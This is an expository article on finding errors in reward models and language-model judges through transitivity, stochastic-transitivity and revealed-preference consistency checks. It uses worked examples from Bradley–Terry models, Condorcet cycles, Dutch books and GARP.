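# Using transitivity and rationality checks to find reward model errors without ground truth

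## Reward models and the axioms of rational preference

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward, which is meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models in place of people to score responses, and a reward model can score millions that no person will read. In the best-known use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and train a language model to produce responses that get high rewards. If the reward model's scores are wrong, the language model learns to produce the wrong responses.

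Errors in a reward model's scores are hard to find because many prompts have no known correct answer to compare them with. Some researchers have therefore used decision theory, the study of rational choice, to test whether a model's judgments are consistent with one another. A model that ranks response A above B, B above C, and C above A is inconsistent, whichever response is best.

### From comparisons to rewards

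The people who supply the data, usually called labellers, see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. A mark of this kind contains no number. To get from marks to numbers, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the Bradley–Terry model in this form:

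P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The model then predicts that a labeller will choose A over B with probability σ(1) = 0.73, B over C with the same probability, and A over C with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same predictions, because the predictions depend only on the differences between rewards.

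The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the labelled pairs. If the labeller chose A over B in the example, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the adjustment pushes B's reward up and A's down.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) sets out assumptions from which the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. Every response has one fixed, true utility. Each labeller sees that utility through a personal bias, and the difference between a labeller's biases towards two responses follows a logistic distribution. Disagreement between labellers is then noise around a single true value, which is a strong assumption to make about taste.

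### Why accuracy is often unavailable

The obvious way to test a reward model is to hold back some labelled pairs and count how often the model scores the labeller's choice higher, but labels cover only a small share of possible responses. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with chatbot arenas, where members of the public vote between the answers of rival systems. One arena compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million votes, so each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one. The reward model must therefore infer the response's reward from features of the text, as it must for responses that nobody has compared.

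Training widens the gap. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) observe in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the language model being trained produces responses unlike those in the labelled data, and the reward model still has to score them. These responses have no labels when their scores matter most.

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, describes preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists, such as when judging which of two poems about a goldfish is better or which tone is kinder. He calls accuracy on reward-model benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy", because the reward model learns to predict choices while developers care about the behaviour of the system they train with it. Some tasks do have ground truth, an independent correct answer. A correct solution to a mathematics problem should score higher than an incorrect one, and a few lines of code can check whether a response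 obeys an instruction to use only lowercase letters. Such tasks are useful for calibrating other tests, but developers need more help with tasks that have no ground truth.

### What exactly to check

A consistency check can have any of four targets, and it is easy to draw a conclusion about one from a test of another.

A scalar reward model scores one response at a time, giving each a single number. If response A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. A search for cycles in the model's rankings will therefore find none, however bad the model is. Other checks may still catch errors, such as testing whether two paraphrases of the same response get similar rewards.

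A pairwise preference model reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. Nothing in this design ties P(A over C) to P(A over B) and P(B over C), so cycles can occur. Some researchers want models to allow cycles. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the pairwise probabilities directly and looks for a system whose responses no rival system can beat more than half the time. That goal makes sense even when preferences are cyclic.

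A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to compare responses. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt that asks for a short explanation, then a verdict for the first assistant, the second, or a tie. It also tells the judge not to let the order or length of the responses influence the verdict. A judge can be inconsistent with only two responses, by changing its verdict when their order is swapped. It can also rate responses one at a time. Those ratings cannot form a cycle, but they may conflict with the judge's own pairwise verdicts.

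Transitivity checks can still be applied to the preference data. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This result concerns only the direction of each preference, and matching the exact percentages with the Bradley–Terry formula requires more. Fitting a reward model to data with a cycle produces no visible failure. Suppose labellers choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Each response wins half of its comparisons overall, so the best-fitting rewards are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance of either response winning in every pair, and the rewards don't reveal the cycle in the data.

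Preference data pooled from many people may not describe any one person's preferences, even if it contains no cycles. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons produces a score that depends on which comparisons developers sampled and which loss function they used, not a neutral "human preference".

### The four axioms

Decision theorists write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", A ≻ B when the preference is strict, and A ~ B for indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two axioms for preferences between any options at all:

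- Completeness: any two options are comparable. For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: preferences carry over along a chain. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A judge that must name a winner satisfies completeness on every pair, so the tester learns nothing about the judge from a pass. Many philosophers also doubt that rationality requires people to have complete preferences. Transitivity has more defenders, who often appeal to the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with cyclic preferences holding the item they started with and less money.

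When the set of options is finite, the two axioms hold if and only if some function u assigns numbers to the options such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Economists have a related condition for purchases made from a budget, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). The numbers in u express only the order of the options, so averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two even gambles, one over options with utilities 2 and 4, the other over options with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the options unchanged but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3.

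This matters for reward models because RLHF averages rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses in the right order, and that is enough for picking the best of several. But Raheja and Pochhi give the standard training objective as the expected reward over the responses a language model might produce, minus a penalty for straying too far from a reference model. Expected reward depends on how far apart the rewards are, as well as on their order.

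John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what preferences must be like for distances to mean something. They considered gambles. Write pA + (1−p)C for a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Two further axioms then apply:

- Continuity: no option is infinitely better or worse than another. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p for which pA + (1−p)C ~ B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. If A ≽ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C for any C and any p.

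Preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank gambles by expected utility for some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Continuity lets us measure utility by comparing outcomes with gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

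Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. In a version of the economist Maurice Allais's example, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people take the $2,500 gamble. The only difference between the two choices is that the second removes a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options. Under independence, removing a common part doesn't change which option is preferred, so no utility function is consistent with both choices if people maximize expected utility.

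Lambert regards the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the result that RLHF relies on to justify a scalar reward. He asserts that essentially none of its conditions hold there, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be intransitive in complex cases, and have many dimensions. This is a lecturer's judgment, not a measurement. Ordinary preference data cannot show whether continuity or independence holds, since labellers compare responses and not gambles between responses. The distances between rewards in a Bradley–Terry model come instead from how often labellers choose one response over another. A's reward exceeds B's by 1 when 73% of labellers would choose A, which may mean that A is much better, or only that nearly everyone notices a slight advantage.

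### A different kind of independence

"Independence" can also refer to independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that does not involve gambles. It requires that adding or removing a third option not change the preference between two others. For example, a diner violates it by choosing apple pie over blueberry, then switching to blueberry after learning that cherry is also available.

The usual version for choice probabilities is stricter. It requires the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B to stay the same whatever else is on offer. The natural extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three or more responses has this property, which leads to awkward results. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, B wins 27% of the time. Adding a near-copy of A, also with reward 2, cuts B's share to 16%, though people who preferred B have no new reason to switch. Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis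 (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, object to this assumption in common reward models because it reduces everyone's preferences to one universal utility function. They also prove that the correlations a better model needs can be learned from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise comparisons.

A scalar reward model that picks the highest-scoring response from any list always satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives in its plain form. But it may well violate the independence axiom when the responses describe gambles, because its score for a 50% chance of a prize need not be consistent with its score for the prize itself.

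### When preferences are probabilities

People and language-model judges do not always make the same choice when given the same options twice. Transitivity therefore has to be restated in terms of choice probabilities, and there is more than one way to do this.

Weak stochastic transitivity depends only on which option in each pair wins more often. It requires that if P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ 1/2. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) explains that when this holds for every triple, the options can be ranked, possibly with ties. Under the same two conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) relates the strong version to a one-dimensional scale, where if B lies between A and C, the distance from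 A to C cannot be shorter than either part. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, note that the Bradley–Terry model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. It does so because r_A − r_C is the sum of r_A − r_B and r_B − r_C.

The triangle inequality comes from a different picture of why choices vary. Suppose that whoever is choosing has several rankings in mind, each perfectly transitive, and draws one at random for each choice. Every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The share of rankings that do both is at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1, so P(A over C) cannot be smaller than that. Rearranged:

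P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The condition must hold under every relabelling of the three options, which means the left-hand side must lie between 0 and 1. For up to five options, a mixture of rankings can explain the choices if and only if all such inequalities hold. For more than five, further inequalities must also hold. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied this test to people with brain injuries, using five items in each category and 15 choices for every pair.

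| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak | Strong | Triangle (left-hand side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | passes | passes | passes (0.58) |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | passes | fails | passes (0.9) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | passes | fails | fails (1.2) |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | fails | passes (0.8) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | fails | fails | fails (1.7) |

The top row is the Bradley–Terry example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Surprisingly, a mixture of coherent rankings can produce the row with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, even though its majority choices form a cycle. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this row to show that weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality are logically independent. The paper's example in the other direction is 1, 1 and 1/2, but because of the exact tie, the result depends on how the weak condition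 is read. The example passes if the condition requires only some ranking that wins at least half the time on every pair, and fails if the condition must hold for every triple in every order. With 0.6 in place of 1/2, it passes under both readings.

The literature also uses "random utility model" in different senses. Wasson and colleagues call the mixture of rankings a "general random utility model". Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but they mean models with one fixed score per option plus independent noise. A mixture of rankings need not satisfy even weak stochastic transitivity, as the 0.6 row shows.

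### Contradiction without an answer key

Each of these conditions can serve as a consistency check, which compares a model's answers with one another without needing to know the correct ones. Such checks also work outside preferences, wherever one output constrains another. In one task, Chawla and colleagues asked language models which of two American cities has the larger population, and found intransitive answers in most of the models. Populations are numbers, so if a model ranks city X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, at least one of those answers is false. A tester can know this without population data, but needs the data to tell which answers are wrong. If X, Y and Z are poems, the three judgments still cannot all come from one ranking, but there is no equivalent data to check them against, so calling any of them an error requires a further argument.

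## What a preference cycle proves about error

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives a short proof that rewards can represent preferences if and only if the preferences contain no cycle.

### Transitivity and reward functions

The theorem concerns a finite set of at least three responses to one prompt and, for each pair, the share of people who prefer one response to the other. It assumes only that no pair is tied at 50%, which an odd number of labellers guarantees. A reward function r captures the preferences if r(A) > r(B) whenever more than half of people prefer A to B. Because this definition depends only on the order of the rewards, the theorem covers every scalar reward function, not just Bradley–Terry ones. It also covers a judge that gives one verdict on each pair, because such a judge is equivalent to a population of one, with shares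 of 0% and 100%.

No reward function can represent a cycle, since it would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If there is no cycle, some response must be unbeaten. Otherwise we could start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it, and since the set is finite, we would eventually return to a response we had already visited, completing a cycle. We can then give the unbeaten response the highest reward, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

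The paper also proves that any set of responses with a cycle contains a cycle of three, so a tester only has to examine triples. Suppose the shortest cycle had four responses: A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A. If D beats B, then B, C and D form a shorter cycle. If B beats D, then A, B and D form one. The same argument shortens any longer cycle. The argument fails if ties are possible, since A might tie with C, and B with D, leaving a cycle of four that contains no cycle of three. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets its judge declare ties and searches for cycles of any length.

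*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the stricter condition for matching the strength of preferences with the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the log-odds of a preference, log(P/(1−P)), equal the difference between the two options' rewards. Rewards can match the probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. For example, if A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

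Data can fail this condition without containing a cycle. Suppose labellers choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. The majorities rank the responses A, B, C, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 2.2. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 135 times and A only 110, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards put B first. Xing constructs a similar case in which labellers notice some differences more easily than others. As a result, the fitted reward ranks two responses the wrong way round, even though every majority favours the better response.

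### Why scalar models never cycle

A scalar reward model is itself a function r, so a search for cycles will find none as long as each response keeps the same reward from one comparison to the next. The same is true of rewards drawn at random. If a developer asks a language-model judge for a fresh rating in each comparison, the ratings may vary and cycles can appear.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) shows how much error this leaves undetected. Fein and colleagues tested five scalar reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer and a correct answer of similar length (184 and 171 words on average), and a correct answer that a language model had padded to 477 words. Padding should not affect how often the correct answer outscores the incorrect one, but it did for all five models. One older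 model favoured padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised padding so much that they often scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues could find these errors because they knew the correct answers.

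*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the ability to represent any pattern in the training data, including cycles, as an advantage of pairwise preference models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a design that represents each response as a list of numbers and combines two lists into one number whose sign reverses when the responses are swapped. In a simple case, responses lie on a circle and each one beats any response less than half a turn clockwise from it, so three evenly spaced responses form a cycle.

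### Three responses and a true ranking

Suppose that a true ranking exists, with A better than B and B better than C. A judge compares the three pairs and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. There are eight possible outcomes:

| Pairs judged wrongly | Resulting order | Probability | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | p³ | 72.9% |
| A–B | B, A, C | p²(1−p) | 8.1% |
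| B–C | A, C, B | p²(1−p) | 8.1% |
| A–C | Cycle | p²(1−p) | 8.1% |
| A–B and B–C | Cycle | p(1−p)² | 0.9% |
| A–B and A–C | B, C, A | p(1−p)² | 0.9% |
| B–C and A–C | C, A, B | p(1−p)² | 0.9% |
| All three | C, B, A | (1−p)³ | 0.1% |

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, identify the same two ways for a cycle to arise: the judge gets only the pair furthest apart wrong, or gets both of the closer pairs wrong. The probability of a cycle is therefore

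p²(1−p) + p(1−p)² = p(1−p)

and the probability of at least one error is 1 − p³. At p = 0.9 these are 9% and 27.1%, so cycles expose a third of the triples that contain an error. The share they expose is p/(1 + p + p²) in general, which never exceeds a third. Most single errors swap two neighbours in the ranking, and the result is a wrong order that is perfectly consistent.

A cycle always contains one or two wrong judgments, but it doesn't show which they are. If the tester has no prior view of the ranking, all three are equally likely to be wrong. At p = 0.9, each judgment in a cycle has a 37% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for a judgment picked at random, so discarding one of the three at random would usually discard a correct judgment. With more responses, a wrong judgment tends to lie on more cycles than a right one, which can help the tester identify it. A triple that passes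 the check still has a 20% chance of containing an error at the same p.

### Reversed judges and biased judges

The formula p(1−p) gives the same value for p and for 1−p, so a judge that is right 90% of the time and a judge that is wrong 90% of the time both produce cycles in 9% of triples. This symmetry holds even when errors are not independent, because reversing all of a judge's verdicts reverses each ranking and the direction of each cycle but does not change the number of cycles.

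The usual summary statistic has the same symmetry. Pokharel and colleagues use the coefficient of consistency, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940. It is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. When errors are independent and there are many responses, it approaches (2p − 1)², which is 0.64 for both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. Statistical work on rankings usually assumes that judges do better than chance, as *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) does in its model of noisy comparisons. That assumption is often reasonable, but it cannot be confirmed from the comparisons alone. It can be checked with a few labelled pairs. Out of ten, the good judge would typically get nine right and the reversed judge one.

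A judge can also consistently favor the wrong quality. If it always prefers the longer answer, its verdicts follow a reward function, the word count, and it never produces a cycle as long as no two answers have the same length. A judge that preferred answers in alphabetical order would also avoid cycles. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that shuffles the candidates at random and then reports every comparison in line with the shuffled order. Each run is perfectly transitive, although a second run would give a different ranking. They acknowledge that their checks cannot detect a judge that is "biased in a perfectly consistent way".

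Real biases usually occur alongside some sensitivity to quality, and the combination need not create cycles. Xing proves that if labellers respond to quality plus a fixed bonus for some feature, such as a familiar format, Bradley–Terry rewards can fit their choices exactly. Suppose A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and B's format earns it a bonus of 1.5. B then totals 2.5 and ranks above A without any inconsistency. Similarly, if C is a fluent but misleading answer that looks better than both A and B, it wins both its comparisons and ranks first in a consistent ranking, despite being the worst of the three.

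*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) splits pairwise data into a part that a single score for each item can explain and a remainder that circulates around loops. Cycle checks examine only the remainder, so they can't detect a bias that acts like a score, which goes entirely into the first part along with real quality.

How common such biases are depends on the model. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured bias towards long answers in 21 language-model judges and found it below 0.011 in every one, whereas studies from 2023 had reported effects of 20–40%. A judge that simply rewards length is now less of a worry, but the scalar models that Fein and colleagues tested still had length biases, some towards short answers.

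Liu and colleagues contrast random errors, which they take to be the main source of cycles, with systematic errors such as always preferring longer answers. Biases that amount to ranking answers by a single score, such as length, don't create cycles, but some other systematic errors do. Suppose a judge picks the better answer when the difference in quality is large, and the longer answer when the difference is small. A is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than C, and A is clearly better than C, while C is the longest and A the shortest. The judge will prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C every time, without any randomness.

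Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, can have different effects depending on how the tester presents the pairs. Take a judge that always chooses the answer shown first:

- If the tester always shows pairs in the order of a fixed list, the judge reproduces the list and there are no cycles.
- If the tester chooses the order at random, the verdicts are coin flips and a quarter of triples are cyclic.
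- If the tester tries both orders and averages the results, every pair is a tie.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that position bias contributed significantly to cycles in the judges they studied, though it was not the only cause. *Reliability without Validity* reports that judges that give the same verdict when asked again often have severe position bias, so repeating the same question is no substitute for varying the order of the responses.

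### When errors depend on the pair

So far, each pair has had the same chance of error. In practice, judges make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, which changes what a cycle rate implies. Each judge below averages 90% accuracy over the three pairs, and errors are still independent. The close pairs are A–B and B–C, and the distant pair is A–C.

| Accuracy on each close pair | Accuracy on the distant pair | Triples with a cycle | Triples with an error | Share of faulty triples exposed |
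|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9.0% | 27.1% | 33% |
| 85% | 100% | 2.3% | 27.8% | 8% |
| 100% | 70% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 100% |

Suppose a judge compares three responses in pairs. If it never errs on the best-versus-worst pair, a cycle requires errors on both closer pairs, so most errors go undetected. If it errs only on the best-versus-worst pair, every error creates a cycle. A tester therefore cannot calculate accuracy from the cycle rate without knowing which pairs the judge gets wrong.

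The evidence suggests that real judges are closer to the second row than the third. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) sorted pairs of speech recordings by the gap between their average human ratings. Even the best reward model misranked at least 40% of the closest pairs, and error rates fell markedly as the gap widened. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare answers from three systems at a time. It produced cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the systems clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21–23% of instructions regardless of how much the systems differed in quality, not far below the 25% expected from coin flips.

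This is partly reassuring for users of cycle checks, because errors on distant pairs are also more damaging. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated judges that all agreed with human choices 60% of the time but disagreed on different pairs. As more of the disagreements fell on pairs that were far apart in a trusted ranking, the judges' agreement with that ranking dropped sharply. A judge that gets distant pairs right and decides close ones by length is much better than one that does the opposite, even though both agree with people equally often. If a judge's errors are random, a low cycle rate is therefore better evidence that it avoids large errors than that it makes fine distinctions well.

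Pokharel and colleagues question whether language models follow this pattern. They prove that if responses are equally spaced on a Bradley–Terry scale, the expected share of cyclic triples falls in proportion to 1/n² as the number of responses n grows, because most triples then contain only distant pairs. When they had three language models prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, the share stayed roughly constant as n increased. They conclude that the models' errors do not depend on the gap between responses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. However, they drew their smaller sets of cases at random from the larger ones. A random sample has the same expected share of cyclic triples as the set it came from, whatever causes the errors, so the constant share is weak evidence for their conclusion.

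Errors can also cluster by prompt. A judge that is always right on four documents out of five and guesses at random on the fifth would have an accuracy of 90%, but only 5% of its triples would be cyclic. A tester who assumed a uniform error rate would infer an accuracy of about 95%. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found clustering of this kind when language-model judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and on the worst document for one judge, 30.4% of triples were cyclic. The paper recommends using cycles to find the documents on which a judge is unreliable, which does not require estimating the judge's accuracy.

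### When errors go together

A judge's errors on a triple may also occur all together instead of independently. Suppose the judge misunderstands one prompt in ten and reverses all three verdicts on it. It is again right 90% of the time, and 10% of triples contain errors, but there are no cycles. A judge that misreads an instruction, or rewards a confident tone on topics it knows little about, might behave like this.

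Correlation also matters when developers combine several judges by majority vote, because voting removes many independent errors and the cycles they cause but preserves mistakes the judges share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, almost the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models from Google. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a model with downloadable weights. A panel of leading models may therefore have fewer cycles than any of its members while keeping many of their common errors. A fall in the cycle rate after voting measures the reduction in independent noise, not the overall gain in accuracy.

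### When there is no true ranking

These calculations assume that a correct order exists. Without one, neither p nor the probability of an error has any meaning. In the standard example, the first of three people ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is transitive and nobody has made a mistake.

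A single judge who compares responses on several criteria could also produce a cycle. Suppose the same three rankings now order the responses by accuracy, clarity and originality, so that A, B and C each do best on a different criterion. If the judge prefers whichever response wins on more criteria, the result is the same cycle. Liu and colleagues accept that preferences over several attributes can be genuinely intransitive, and that a method that removes cycles may discard valid judgments. Their guarantees hold only if a true ranking exists and cycles come mainly from random error.

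The theorem still applies, so no scalar reward can agree with all three majorities, and a developer who trains a reward model must overrule at least one of them. In the example, the majorities are the same size and everyone's ranking is equally coherent, so the data give no reason to overrule one majority rather than another.

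## Tests built on representation theorems

Representation theorems state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function or a probability distribution, could have produced it. A simple example is the theorem that rewards can represent preferences if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using three richer theorems to test language models and other AI systems, and to penalise incoherence in training.

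The proposal depends on both directions of "if and only if". If a system pursues a coherent objective, it must satisfy the axioms, so a violation rules out every such objective. In most audits of language models, the auditor uses only this direction, picking a few properties and counting violations. Conversely, if a system's answers satisfy all the axioms, some objective explains every answer, so no further test of the same answers can show that the system is irrational in the relevant sense. A hand-picked list of checks gives no such guarantee. Satisfying all the axioms gives it only for the answers collected so far, so the next question may still expose a violation.

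Andrews needs theorems about finite sets of answers. This rules out some classic axioms, such as continuity, which has no consequences for a finite list of options. Two of the three theorems come from the study of revealed preference, in which economists infer preferences from what people buy. In each test, a program generates choice problems, the model answers them in a fixed role, such as a forecaster or a shopper, and the tester computes a penalty that is zero when the answers are coherent. The role is fixed because the theorems describe a single decision-maker, and a model may reasonably answer differently in different roles.

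### Probabilities and guaranteed losses

The first theorem, which the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in the 1930s, concerns beliefs. Suppose a model states a probability p(E) for each of several events and must accept bets at those odds. A bettor with stake b on event E gains b(1 − p(E)) if E happens and loses b·p(E) if it does not. A negative stake is a bet against E. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that gives the bettor a profit whatever happens. According to the theorem, no Dutch book exists if and only if some probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities.

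Andrews's penalty is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

L(p) = max_b min_j Σ_i b_i (1_i(ω_j) − p(E_i)), subject to Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

Here each ω_j is a possible combination of events, and 1_i(ω_j) is 1 if event i happens in that combination and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the stakes b_i to make the worst outcome as profitable as possible. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

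Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of rain in Boston tomorrow, 60% in New York, and 20% in both. These answers pass the check that rain in both cities is no more likely than rain in either city alone, but they are incoherent because they imply that the chance of rain in at least one city is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1. A bettor can stake a third of a unit against rain in Boston, a third against rain in New York, and a third on rain in both. The profit is 0.37 if both cities stay dry and 0.03 otherwise, so L(p) is 0.03.

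The penalty L(p) is also the smallest margin that lets the model become coherent by adjusting each stated probability by no more than that margin. This follows from the theory of linear programs. In the example, the margin is 3⅓ percentage points, and the adjusted probabilities are 66⅔%, 56⅔% and 23⅓%.

The tester doesn't need to know whether it rained, but does need a list of every possible combination of events, and twenty unrelated events have over a million. Andrews suggests starting from a short list of combinations and defining the events in terms of them, which keeps the program small. Andrews also cites several studies in which language models gave incoherent probabilities, including models that reasoned at length before answering.

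### Purchases and GARP

The economist Sydney Afriat proved the second theorem in 1967. Its data are a series of purchases. In purchase t, a chooser facing prices p_t spends their whole income on a bundle of goods x_t. Bundle x_s would have cost p_t·x_s at those prices.

- Bundle x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s if p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t, because the chooser could have afforded x_s and bought x_t instead.
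- Bundle x_t is revealed preferred to x_s if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x_t to x_s.
- The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, then p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s. In other words, x_t must not have been cheaper than x_s when the chooser bought x_s.

By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they all maximize the same continuous, concave and increasing utility function, each within its own budget. The theorem excludes the trivial explanation that the chooser is indifferent between all bundles, which would fit any purchases.

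A shopper with an income of 10 buys two units of one good and four of another, written (2,4), at prices (1,2). At prices (2,1), the same shopper buys (4,2). Each bundle costs 10 when bought, and would have cost 8 when the shopper bought the other. The first purchase shows that the shopper prefers (2,4) to (4,2), even when (4,2) costs 2 less. The second purchase shows the reverse, so the choices violate GARP and no increasing utility function explains both. Buying (4,3) at the first prices and (3,4) at the second would have satisfied GARP, since each bundle would have been over budget, at 11, when the shopper bought the other.

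With more purchases, a computer can look for cycles or for a solution to a set of inequalities that Afriat showed to be equivalent to GARP. The unknowns are a utility u_t for each bundle and a positive number λ_t for the value of extra income in each purchase:

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t), for all s and t

In the example, these require u_2 − u_1 ≤ −2λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

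GARP either holds or fails, so Andrews turns to a continuous measure that Afriat introduced in 1973, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). It relaxes GARP by ignoring comparisons between bundles of similar cost. Under the relaxed version, e-GARP, x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s only if p_t·x_s ≤ e·p_t·x_t, where e is between 0 and 1. The index is the largest e at which the violations disappear:

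CCEI = sup{e ∈ [0,1] : the purchases satisfy e-GARP}

In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80% of the budget. Both comparisons count when e is above 0.8, and neither counts when it is below. The CCEI is therefore 0.8, and Andrews's penalty, 1 − CCEI, is 0.2.

The CCEI can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Suppose the shopper's second purchase had been (4,3) at prices (1.75, 1). That bundle would have cost exactly 10 at the first prices, while (2,4) would have cost only 7.5 at the second. GARP fails, but any e below 1 removes the first comparison and breaks the cycle. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the tester draws prices independently from continuous distributions, and if each choice uses up the budget and depends only on its own prices and income. The result doesn't cover whole-number prices or a conversation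 in which the model can see its earlier purchases.

### Beliefs and utilities together

A model could have coherent probabilities and coherent tastes but fail to combine them when outcomes are uncertain. The third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015), covers this case. The chooser buys assets that each pay one dollar in a single state of the world, such as rain, and nothing otherwise. The theorem gives the exact condition under which a set of portfolios could have been chosen by someone who has a single set of beliefs, maximizes expected utility, and values each extra dollar no more than the last.

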